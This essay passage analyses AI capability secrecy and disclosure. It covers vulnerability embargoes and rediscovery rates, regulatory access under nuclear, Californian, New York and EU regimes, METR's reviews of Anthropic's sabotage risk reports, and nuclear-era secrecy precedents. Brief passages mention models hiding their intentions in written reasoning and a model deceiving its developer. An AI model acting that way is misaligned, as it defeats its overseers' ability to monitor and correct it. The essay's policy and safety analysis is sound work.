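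In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed at the time. He expects more such cases, because Anthropic had then reported only about a tenth of what it had found and the rest was waiting for human review. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as public.

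None of these is a yearly rate that could replace RAND's. Bagnall gave an impression from one project, and a duplicate report might arrive a day or a year after the original. Garrity's 18 cases could include flaws that maintainers fixed during other work. The counts also leave out criminals, who matter most here, because they don't report the flaws they find. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of agents that search mobile apps for flaws, acknowledges this limit. It defines a "previously unreported" flaw as one that is absent from the public record and that its own researchers had not already reported, so somebody else could be using such a flaw in secret.

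Comparing the flaws that different companies find could give a better estimate. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by November. The two companies are probably searching many of the same programs. The share of flaws on both lists would directly measure how often one model finds what another has found, but Anthropic does not name a flaw's project in its ledger until the disclosure period ends.

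### One embargo, worked through

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its early-access programme, describes the usual practice of publishing a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. If the patch arrives on day 90, the details stay secret for about 135 days.

Let *r* be the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within a year, and suppose that the chance is equally spread over the year. The chance of rediscovery within *t* days is then

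*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365).

At RAND's estimated yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7%, the chance *P* that someone else finds a flaw during a 135-day embargo is about 2%. At a yearly rate of 20%, more than three times RAND's estimate, *P* would be about 8%, and a maintainer could still expect more than nine embargoes in ten to end without rediscovery. But if all 5,087 flaws Anthropic reported were embargoed for the full 135 days, others would find about 109 of them at the lower rate and about 400 at the higher.

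If all the duplicates in Bagnall's one-third figure had arrived within 135 days, which he does not claim, the yearly rate would be about 67%, which is in a different range.

A flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview, could stay under embargo until 20 August. If the diffusion lag was exactly four months, others had a comparable model from 7 August, roughly two weeks before that date. If the lag was seven months, AISI's upper figure, they would not have one until 7 November, long after publication. But a flaw that Anthropic reported on 1 September could stay secret until 14 January, so even the longer lag would leave 68 days in which others could search with a model as good as the one that found it.

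The calculation makes several assumptions that may be wrong at the same time. It gives every flaw the same chance of rediscovery, although a popular browser attracts far more searchers than an obscure driver. It treats the searchers as independent, although many may use the same model. It also assumes a constant rate, but the release of a good open-weight model would probably produce a burst of discoveries in the following weeks. The 2% may therefore be about right for the first four months and much too low for the last two weeks. The estimate could also be too high, because a capable model finds a particular flaw only if someone points it at the right program and pays for the runs.

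The lag and the rediscovery rate thus limit how long different kinds of secrets last. Withholding only a model's success rate probably gives no protection after four to seven months, but the location of an obscure flaw may stay secret much longer. An unusual method in biology could also stay secret longer, because another model might not propose it even if it scored as well on the test.

Shorter embargoes are not necessarily the answer, because a maintainer who publishes early to beat a rediscoverer may help a different attacker. Bagnall pointed out that language models also make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more than before that everyone patches at once. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped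 them to users.

### What a few months were worth

A delay of a few months may still be worth having if it lets defenders finish repairs before the capability spreads. The delay matters most against moderately skilled attackers (Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone"), who have to wait for a model they can download. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, provides the best evidence so far on how defenders use such a delay.

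Organisations that own their code used their access well. Anthropic reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In a comparison that does not depend on Anthropic's reports, Mosk found that the firms with access took no longer than before to fix a reported flaw, even though they were handling many more.

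Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had a harder time. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to them and that they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic had already addressed part of this criticism, noting that most of the reports were still within their 90-day window and that it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released without an advisory.

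More time has helped only somewhat. By 2 November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of Anthropic's reports but had patched only about one in eight of all the flaws reported. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that an outside security firm checked first, and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. The two groups may also differ in age and severity, so the outside review may not explain the whole gap. Low fix rates for bulk reports are not new. Within 90 days, maintainers fixed 26% of the Linux bugs reported by an automated tester that predates language models. They have fixed 82 of the 87 flaws reported by Big Sleep, a Google AI system that sends far fewer reports.

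The unpatched flaws may be less serious than their ratings suggest. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainer, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Even so, many serious flaws in open-source software were still unpatched when GLM-5.3 came out. The delay gave defenders a list of these flaws to fix, but it ended before they had finished.

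The evidence on attacks is encouraging but easy to overstate. Mosk found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the participating firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. The share fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share halves even though nobody is safer. His results show fairly clearly that the extra disclosures did not bring extra attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that the programme prevented any. Lbath and colleagues also found no general acceleration in attacks. Among flaws that attackers exploited within 90 days of disclosure, the median time to a listed attack has stayed between two and five days since 2022. Attackers may not yet be using these models on a large scale, or the public catalogues may not capture what they do.

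The reply therefore has real support, which is strongest for firms that could patch their own products. But Anthropic withheld the model and the locations of unrepaired flaws, and published the capability finding on the first day. According to its May update, the project had already prompted many organisations outside the programme to search their own code with models on general sale. They could hardly have responded this way if the finding had been kept secret. Secrecy might have lengthened the lag by keeping some rivals from hurrying to build a similar model. Nobody can measure that effect from this case, because Anthropic announced the finding. Z.ai would presumably have trained its model to find flaws anyway, since AI systems were already finding them in 2025.

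## Who sees the full report when there is no licence

In April 2026 Anthropic itself decided which parts of the Mythos Preview finding to publish. The operator of a nuclear plant can't make that kind of decision alone, because the agency that licenses its reactor also knows about the weakness. Premise 4 of the argument for secrecy describes this arrangement, in which a competent authority sees the full version until someone makes the repair. AI developers in the United States and the European Union can release a model without a regulator's permission, so it matters who else reads what they withhold and what that reader can do about it.

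### What a nuclear licence adds to secrecy

NRC inspectors check plants themselves instead of waiting for a plant to send a report. Resident inspectors work at the plants, and others visit to examine particular parts of the security programme. According to a news release by NRC (2022), inspectors who find a security fault make sure that the licensee takes compensatory measures, and the agency does not release the details.

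If the licensee is slow, the NRC can send it a notice of violation, fine it or issue an order, including an order to shut down a reactor. The NRC can issue an order even if the licensee has broken no rule, as long as the order is needed to protect public health or safety.

Congress in turn supervises the NRC. The Atomic Energy Act requires the agency to report at least once a year to one Senate committee and one House committee on the results of its security exercises and on what licensees did to correct the faults. The agency must write the report in both classified and unclassified form.

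The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2021 shows how much the agency thinks it can safely publish. Inspectors carried out 176 security inspections at power plants and two fuel factories and made 66 findings, 64 of them of very low significance. Of the 60 findings at power plants, 20 concerned cybersecurity and 13 concerned access control. The NRC names the 12 power plants that held a force-on-force exercise that year. It reports that one exercise was ineffective, meaning that the licensee did not show it could carry out its protective strategy properly, but it does not name the plant. A family living near Turkey Point in Florida, one of the 12, cannot tell from the report whether the ineffective exercise took place there.

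The agency also does not tell the public exactly how serious the worst security findings were. It normally grades findings, from least to most serious, as green, white, yellow or red. For security findings, the public sees only green or blue, and blue can mean any of the three higher grades. The Commission ordered this in 2004 so that a potential adversary could not pick out the weakest plants. An AI developer that followed the same practice would publish how many worrying results it had found and on what subjects, but withhold the details of each.

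The number of findings a regulator reports depends on how thoroughly it inspects. At six other plants, the pandemic reduced the 2021 exercise to limited drills. Inspectors there did not evaluate the alarm stations or intrusion detectors and gave no overall result. The NRC told Congress that shorter visits may have contributed to the fall in findings, so readers could at least take that into account when interpreting the low number.

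A licensing system also puts every operator under the same secrecy rules. Every plant must protect the adversary characteristics document, and none can publish it to reassure investors or win an argument.

### What California lets developers redact

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

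Under the statute, no official routinely receives the retained text. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect something, whereas a nuclear inspector can examine the files without one.

The redaction rule may also cover less than it seems to, because the law requires only summaries, which always leave things out. A developer that reduces ten pages of results on virus production to one sentence has probably not redacted anything in the legal sense, and so would not have to explain what it left out.

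State officials receive some documents that the public cannot see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office may show them only to staff with "a specific need to know", which is almost the test for Safeguards Information. But the developer writes the summary, and the duty covers only internal use. If a test showed that customers could use a model to help grow a virus, the public would get a summary of the result and the developer could keep the full version.

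Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of incident involve actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A finding that a model can write working software attacks would not count as an incident, and neither would an unexploited gap in a fence.

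From 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report on these incidents each year. The NRC's report to Congress is similar in form, but it covers faults that the NRC's own inspectors went looking for, whereas California's office will depend on others to report incidents.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Since the company writes the framework, the state is partly enforcing the company's own promises. The act gives no official the power to order a repair or take a model off the market.

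An employee may come closest to doing an inspector's job. The law bars a developer from silencing or punishing staff who assess or manage these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. These employees may well know what was redacted. But unlike a scheduled inspection, this safeguard depends on an employee deciding to risk their career.

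### New York's two versions

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gave officials more access. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it required large developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, send the division a summary report of the audit and publish it with appropriate redactions.

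That text never took effect. Davis Polk explains that the governor had signed the act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amendment repealed and replaced the original article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law has no third-party audit requirement or whistleblower protection, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, developers can redact on almost the same grounds as in California, and must likewise justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

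Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. It must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes owners. This requirement resembles a licence, but the developer meets it by filing and paying, and does not have to persuade anyone that the model is safe.

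The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), or $365,000 for a year. The maximum penalty for violating the act's other duties is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to BillTrack50. The provision could still become more useful than it looks, because the office that receives the statements decides what they must contain and might ask developers to list what they have withheld from their public reports, and why.

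Illinois is keeping the idea of an audit, but its audits do not begin until 2028.

### Europe's AI Office and the White House accord

The European Union gives officials far more of the text. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply, and those that sign it agree to send the office a report on each of their most capable models by the time the model goes on the market. The office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The public may get only a summary, from which the company can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards.

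The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, including against companies that did not sign the code. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office therefore has most of the NRC's powers, but companies do not need its permission to start.

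The US federal government has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. An auditor might read everything a company withholds, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so the auditor could act on that information only as far as the company allowed.

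| Arrangement | Who sees the withheld material | What that reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licence | NRC inspectors; two committees of Congress receive a fuller report than the public | Fine the operator, order a repair, or shut the reactor down |
| California | The developer keeps it for five years; a state office gets summaries of risks from internal use | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
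| New York, from January 2027 | The developer keeps it for five years; a state office gets disclosure statements | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations; $1,000 a day for not filing |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office | Fine the company, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| White House accord | Possibly an external auditor | Nothing that a court would enforce |
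| METR's reviews of Anthropic | METR staff | Advise Anthropic, and publish an opinion unless Anthropic vetoes it |

### METR as a private reader

Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access its staff had in the first review. They saw the unredacted report, a draft of an internal critique, sample test data and the company's written answers to a checklist of assumptions. To check those answers, they asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time they published.

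Anthropic had redacted details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ from one another, and how its internal research was going. METR judged that the redactions struck a reasonable balance. Only two kinds of redacted material affected METR's conclusions, one of which was an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into the Opus 4 model. METR recommended summarising this material. The published report still omits the estimate, but it now discloses that Anthropic shared it with METR, an outside organisation.

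METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the five redactions in Anthropic's report on its Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four of them and public safety for the fifth. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

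Four of these five redactions protected the company's commercial interests, and at most one resembles a nuclear plant's secrecy about its alarms. Nobody outside the company could have confirmed this without the full text. The sample is tiny, and the report concerns sabotage by the model itself, so reports on biological weapons may have a different mix. Still, the proportion counts against defending AI redactions in general by comparing them to those for reactors.

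A review of redactions can also miss most of what a company leaves out. Anthropic told METR things in private correspondence that do not appear in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude them. The gap was wider in the third case, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR had no redactions to judge in the section it reviewed, but that section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was not enough to show it.

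Anthropic checked all three reviews under a nondisclosure agreement. The check led to no changes in the first. In the second, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of the second and third reviews. It did not use the veto, and METR hopes to limit such checks to redactions in future. But when a company can veto reviews of itself, readers cannot tell how many more they would have seen without the veto. The NRC, by contrast, does not need a plant's consent to tell Congress that an exercise failed.

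METR obtained better terms for a wider exercise early in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how the company used and monitored those models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four had the right to approve the public version, but each could redact or anonymise its own nonpublic information, or leave partway through without any announcement. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it objected to redactions.

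Even this kind of review depends on someone asking for it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, may request an outside review of its risk reports. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 edition. Anthropic's technical employees could generally read the text redacted from the Opus 4.6 report, so hundreds of people may have read material that no safety regulator has seen.

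### Whether anyone can compel a correction

Critics of AI secrecy can argue that, without a licence, nobody can make a developer fix what it hides. This was largely true everywhere until August 2026, and it still is in the United States. The main American exception is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to suspend an Anthropic model under export-control law. That law is poorly suited to the purpose because using it does not give officials a right to read the company's test results. In Europe the argument no longer holds, at least formally, because the AI Office can read the results and require changes.

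Defenders of the developers can reply that software flaws get fixed without licensing. No agency has to approve a web browser before its release, yet maintainers repair flaws that outsiders report, partly because the outsiders will eventually publish them. This argument holds for a weakness that an outsider finds, such as a way around a hosted model's refusals.

The threat of publication does not work for what developers find in their own tests, because it requires the finder and the maintainer to be different people, and a developer that tests its own model is both. METR could in principle have been the finder, but it had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The threat does not always work even in software, where a backlog of flaws that Anthropic reported remains unpatched.

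An outside reader with no formal power can still get some things corrected. During the 2025 review, Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This only required changing a document, which a company will do more readily than delay a product.

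Audits and confidential filing could provide much of the missing oversight. A California office already receives confidential summaries, and developers there must keep the text they redact for five years. The legislature could require them to file that text with the office too, which would add little work. It would also need to give someone the power to act on the text. At present METR reads the full text without any power to act on it, and California's Attorney General, who has some power, does not routinely see it.

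A state emergency office that held every developer's worst findings would be an obvious target for thieves. It may also lack the expertise to understand them. The NRC employs people who know about fences and guards, but an office that mostly prepares for fires and floods may not have anyone who can judge a test on virus production. If no one there read and understood the reports, filing them would satisfy the wording of Premise 4 without protecting anyone. The office might borrow experts from federal agencies, some of which have already tested AI models for nuclear risks.

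An official can order a developer to repair a filter, but the only effective order for a dangerous ability may be to limit or stop the model's release. That order can come after release if the company hosts the model, since it can withdraw the model from its own servers, but for an open-weight model the order has to come before the first download. The EU's code lets a company deliver its report on the day of release, so the AI Office might first read about a dangerous ability when the model is already on thousands of computers.

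Only a rule requiring permission before release would deal with that case. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill close to such a rule, which would bar a company from deploying an advanced AI system unless it took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. A licence is therefore less necessary than the critics suggest for hosted models, and more necessary for open-weight ones.

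### Whether one developer's silence binds the next

Another objection to the missing licence is that one developer's secrecy doesn't bind any other developer. Suppose a company withholds how often its model helps amateurs get past a difficult stage of growing a virus. A rival with a similar model may run a similar test and publish the result, or release the model for anyone to download. The first company's secrecy would then have deprived the public of a warning and protected them only until the rival acted.

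The new laws do not prevent this. Under California's law, a developer "may" make redactions but does not have to. The law even requires a large rival to publish a summary of its own results. The nuclear rules, by contrast, require everyone who holds Safeguards Information to protect it.

This difference hardly matters for a facility vulnerability. Other plants do not know about one plant's alarm gap, so it is irrelevant whether they would keep it secret. Binding every operator matters when they all hold the same information, as with the adversary characteristics document, or could each discover it. AI developers could each discover the same capability finding, so the complaint is much stronger against AI secrecy than it would be against a single unlicensed power station.

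No general rule binds everyone who finds a software flaw either, so anyone who discovers one independently can publish it the same day. This is tolerable because software flaws are supposed to stay secret only briefly, unlike a biological finding that a developer wants to withhold for years.

Audits and confidential filing would not help much here. An auditor who has read one company's secret cannot tell a second company to keep quiet about the same thing without revealing it. But an auditor who reads several companies' files could at least tell a company when its secret is out of date because others have reached the same result. METR could have done this in early 2026, when it held nonpublic information from four developers. It chose to avoid inviting comparisons between them, which was understandable because any of them could have withdrawn.

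Companies could also agree among themselves on what to withhold. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers are a start, but they are voluntary, and a company that expects a rival to publish a finding has little reason to withhold it.

A licence would work better, though not as well as it does for reactors, which are easier to license because they stay where they are built. An American licence could bind every developer in the United States, including those that now sign no agreement, but not Z.ai, the Chinese company that released GLM-5.3. The EU's law reaches foreign companies that sell in Europe, but a person elsewhere can download an open-weight model even if its maker sells nothing there.

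Even within one country, the licence would have to cover more than the developers. University researchers and hobbyists can run their own tests on an open-weight model and publish what they find. A government could bind them only by forbidding them to publish results they had worked out without seeing the secret.

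## Earlier attempts to keep general knowledge secret

American law already forbids people from publishing certain results they worked out themselves, but only results about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials. This ban is more like secrecy about an AI capability finding than the rules on fences and alarms are, because it covers how a kind of weapon works rather than where one plant is weak. Biologists argued over whether to keep similar knowledge secret in 2011 and 2012, when two laboratories wanted to publish experiments on bird flu.

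### Secret from the moment of writing

The legal category is Restricted Data, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines in the words of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. All such data belongs to the category until the government removes it.

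Most US secrets are classified because an official decided they needed protection, but Restricted Data is secret without any such decision. If a physicist with no government job works out a principle of weapon design, the government's position is that her notes are secret as soon as she writes them. Lawyers call the category "born secret" or "born classified". Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, traces the practice to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its managers treated all information on atomic energy as secret and gave little thought to principles for releasing any until the war was nearly over.

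Scientists began keeping fission research secret before any law required it. According to *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter on how the US government releases secrets, some American physicists realised in early 1939 that a bomb might be possible and tried to persuade their colleagues to withhold results on nuclear fission. That attempt failed, but a second, begun late that year, had succeeded by the middle of 1940. The military took no interest in either. AI developers who choose to withhold findings are in roughly the same position, although the physicists were also motivated by a war in Europe and soon handed responsibility for secrecy to the government.

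Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law in 1946. Officials could then release information only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security", and they released relatively little. The 1954 act relaxed the test to whether publication posed an "undue risk", partly so that civilians could use some of the knowledge and the United States could share some with other countries. The government released more because secrecy had begun to obstruct its other goals, not because anyone had fixed a vulnerability.

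### What the Smyth Report released and held back

After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible and could pursue one with that knowledge. *Declassifying Classified Information* for this reason counts the explosion itself as the first major release of atomic secrets. In Bostrom's terms this was an idea hazard, and no censor could have prevented it once the United States had used the weapon. A company that sells access to an AI model is in a similar position, because customers will soon find out what the model can do whether or not the safety report mentions it.

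Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Each item in the Smyth Report had to meet three requirements:

- It was important to understanding the project as a whole, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could deduce or guess it from what they knew and from the project's success.
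- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The group could have 15 members, no more than five of them senior.

The last requirement includes a numerical test of rediscovery, which AI companies' redaction policies generally lack. A developer could write its own, for example by promising to publish any result that a university group could reproduce within a year using open-weight models. Open models catch up quickly on cyber tasks, so that promise would cover most success rates at attacking software.

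In a piece published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, Smyth later recalled that the physicist Richard Tolman checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph against the written criteria. The published report was mostly basic physics. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) uses Smyth's letters to show what was cut. Smyth left nearly all the numerical constants out of an early draft, and then had to remove the engineering of the bomb, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The report gave only two paragraphs to the plutonium works at Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources.

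General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the metallurgy and chemistry left out because the average scientist could not do that work without materials he had no way of getting. This fits the one-year test, under which the work most worth hiding was what a college laboratory could not repeat. But the omission also gave readers a lopsided account of the bomb's development, and for years Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists who felt he had left them out.

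Publishing the Smyth Report helped protect what remained secret. Thousands of people were about to leave the Manhattan Project and would want to talk about it. The report showed them how much they could say, and Groves used its foreword to threaten them with the Espionage Act if they disclosed more. He even wanted more names included, because scientists who felt they had not received credit might reveal secrets while claiming it. Smyth gave a different reason in his introduction, arguing that citizens cannot decide national policy unless they are informed. Both reasons could apply to an AI company, whose employees would find it easier to keep secrets if a public document specified exactly what was no longer secret.

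The withheld parts did not stay secret from the Soviet Union for long. Von Hippel notes in *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, supplied the design of the Nagasaki weapon, which Soviet scientists tested before any design of their own. The test took place in 1949, four years after Nagasaki. Von Hippel adds that other countries found the Smyth Report useful for teaching but had to work out the details themselves. The secrecy hindered countries without spies more than it hindered the Soviet Union, the rival that most worried Washington.

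In November 1945 Groves asked a committee under Tolman to decide what else to release. Its members doubted that hiding scientific information could help the country's security in the long term. They thought close control of much of it might be justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the United States "disastrously" over perhaps twenty. They sorted the project's information into three classes. The government could release the first at once, the second at a date that depended on how likely and how near war seemed, and the third only after the threat of atomic warfare had really fallen. The last two classes are a precedent for an AI developer that makes publication depend on preparations by others rather than on the repair of a flaw.

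### The N-th Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, American analysts were worrying about the "Nth country", whichever country might build nuclear weapons next. Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, tested what such a country could achieve without access to secrets (National Security Archive, 2025). In the spring of 1964, it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb powerful enough to matter militarily, using only published sources. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

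Livermore let the designers use computers and get unclassified technical help, but required them to avoid contact with classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through a facial expression. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort.

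Whether the design would have worked is less certain than popular retellings suggest. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior Livermore weapons designer, told the designers it would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), Wellerstein objected that the declassified summary gave no sign that anyone except the designers expected success. Livermore's own calculations disagreed with some of the designers' figures, and its reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The records that the Archive published in 2025 weaken Wellerstein's objection, because in one Frank describes the experiment to officials as a success, and in another a State Department official calls the design workable. But the calculations are still secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question. The evidence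 supports the claim that able physicists could produce a plausible design from the open literature by 1967, but it does not show that they could have relied on that design.

The three physicists were also unusually able. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The designers pointed out that they had an advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who had not been sure that a bomb was possible. Knowing from Hiroshima that it was possible still saved people effort twenty years later.

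It took about two decades for the general secret of bomb design to come within reach of a small team, but outsiders took only months to reproduce the AI capabilities they have matched so far. A government that can expect twenty years of protection has a much better case for secrecy than a company that can expect six months.

The officials also set a useful precedent in how they handled the result. They allowed people to say that the designers had used only unclassified sources and that the experiment had succeeded. Everything else was Restricted Data, and government reviewers have since blacked out even the list of publications the designers consulted. Anyone could have found those publications in a library, but knowing which ones to read would have shortened the search. An AI developer could give the same reason for withholding a transcript in which its model draws only on textbooks, but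 it could not cite Livermore as a precedent for hiding that the model had succeeded.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that a collection of public facts could still be Restricted Data if someone combined them in a harmful way.

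Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, first with a temporary order on 9 March and then with a preliminary injunction. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country finish sooner by avoiding some approaches that don't work. He thought a delay could be valuable even if other countries were bound to get the weapon eventually.

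Warren disputed the claim that the information was easy to find by observing that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American one. This is weak evidence because, by his own account, a country also needed an industrial base that few had. The number might have been the same even if the design had been widely available.

Warren also compared the two mistakes he could make. Banning a harmless article would infringe the freedom of the press, while allowing a dangerous one could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This argument supports secrecy whenever the possible harm is large enough, however little publication adds to the chance of it. Anyone who applies it to an AI finding needs to estimate how much publication would add to that chance, as well as describe the catastrophe.

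He argued more convincingly that people did not need technical details of the bomb to debate nuclear policy. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that the government's secrecy was oppressive and ineffective, and the details were arguably his proof. But most readers judging a weapon or an AI model need to know what it can do and who controls it.

MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several more threatened to. The government gave up, an appeals court vacated the injunction,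 and Morland's article appeared in November, eight months after the first order. By then, the attempt to suppress the article had given its subject far more publicity than a small magazine could have.

It also made the dispute hard for the defendants to follow. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have restricted what they could write. They therefore could not attend the closed hearing, and their lawyers could not tell them what happened there. Warren later explained why he refused to lift the injunction in a secret opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read.

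Since publication, only two more countries, India and North Korea, have claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb, and experts dispute India's claim. That small number is hard to credit to the secrecy, which had failed.

### Why computing power is not like plutonium

The better explanation is that a bomb needs material as well as knowledge. The Livermore designers' report put the typical cost of a reactor and processing plants for plutonium at $60 million in the money of the day. Running them would cost about $10 million a year and take several hundred people. Plutonium was the main expense of the weapon. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that undergoes the bomb's chain reaction, as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. A leaked design is therefore only part of what a new nuclear power needs, and governments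 can guard and count the material and inspect the factories that make it.

This barrier may be weakening a little, although a model cannot supply plutonium. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) warns that advanced AI could help malicious actors overcome some of the physical, technical and logistical obstacles to acquiring nuclear material or sabotaging a plant.

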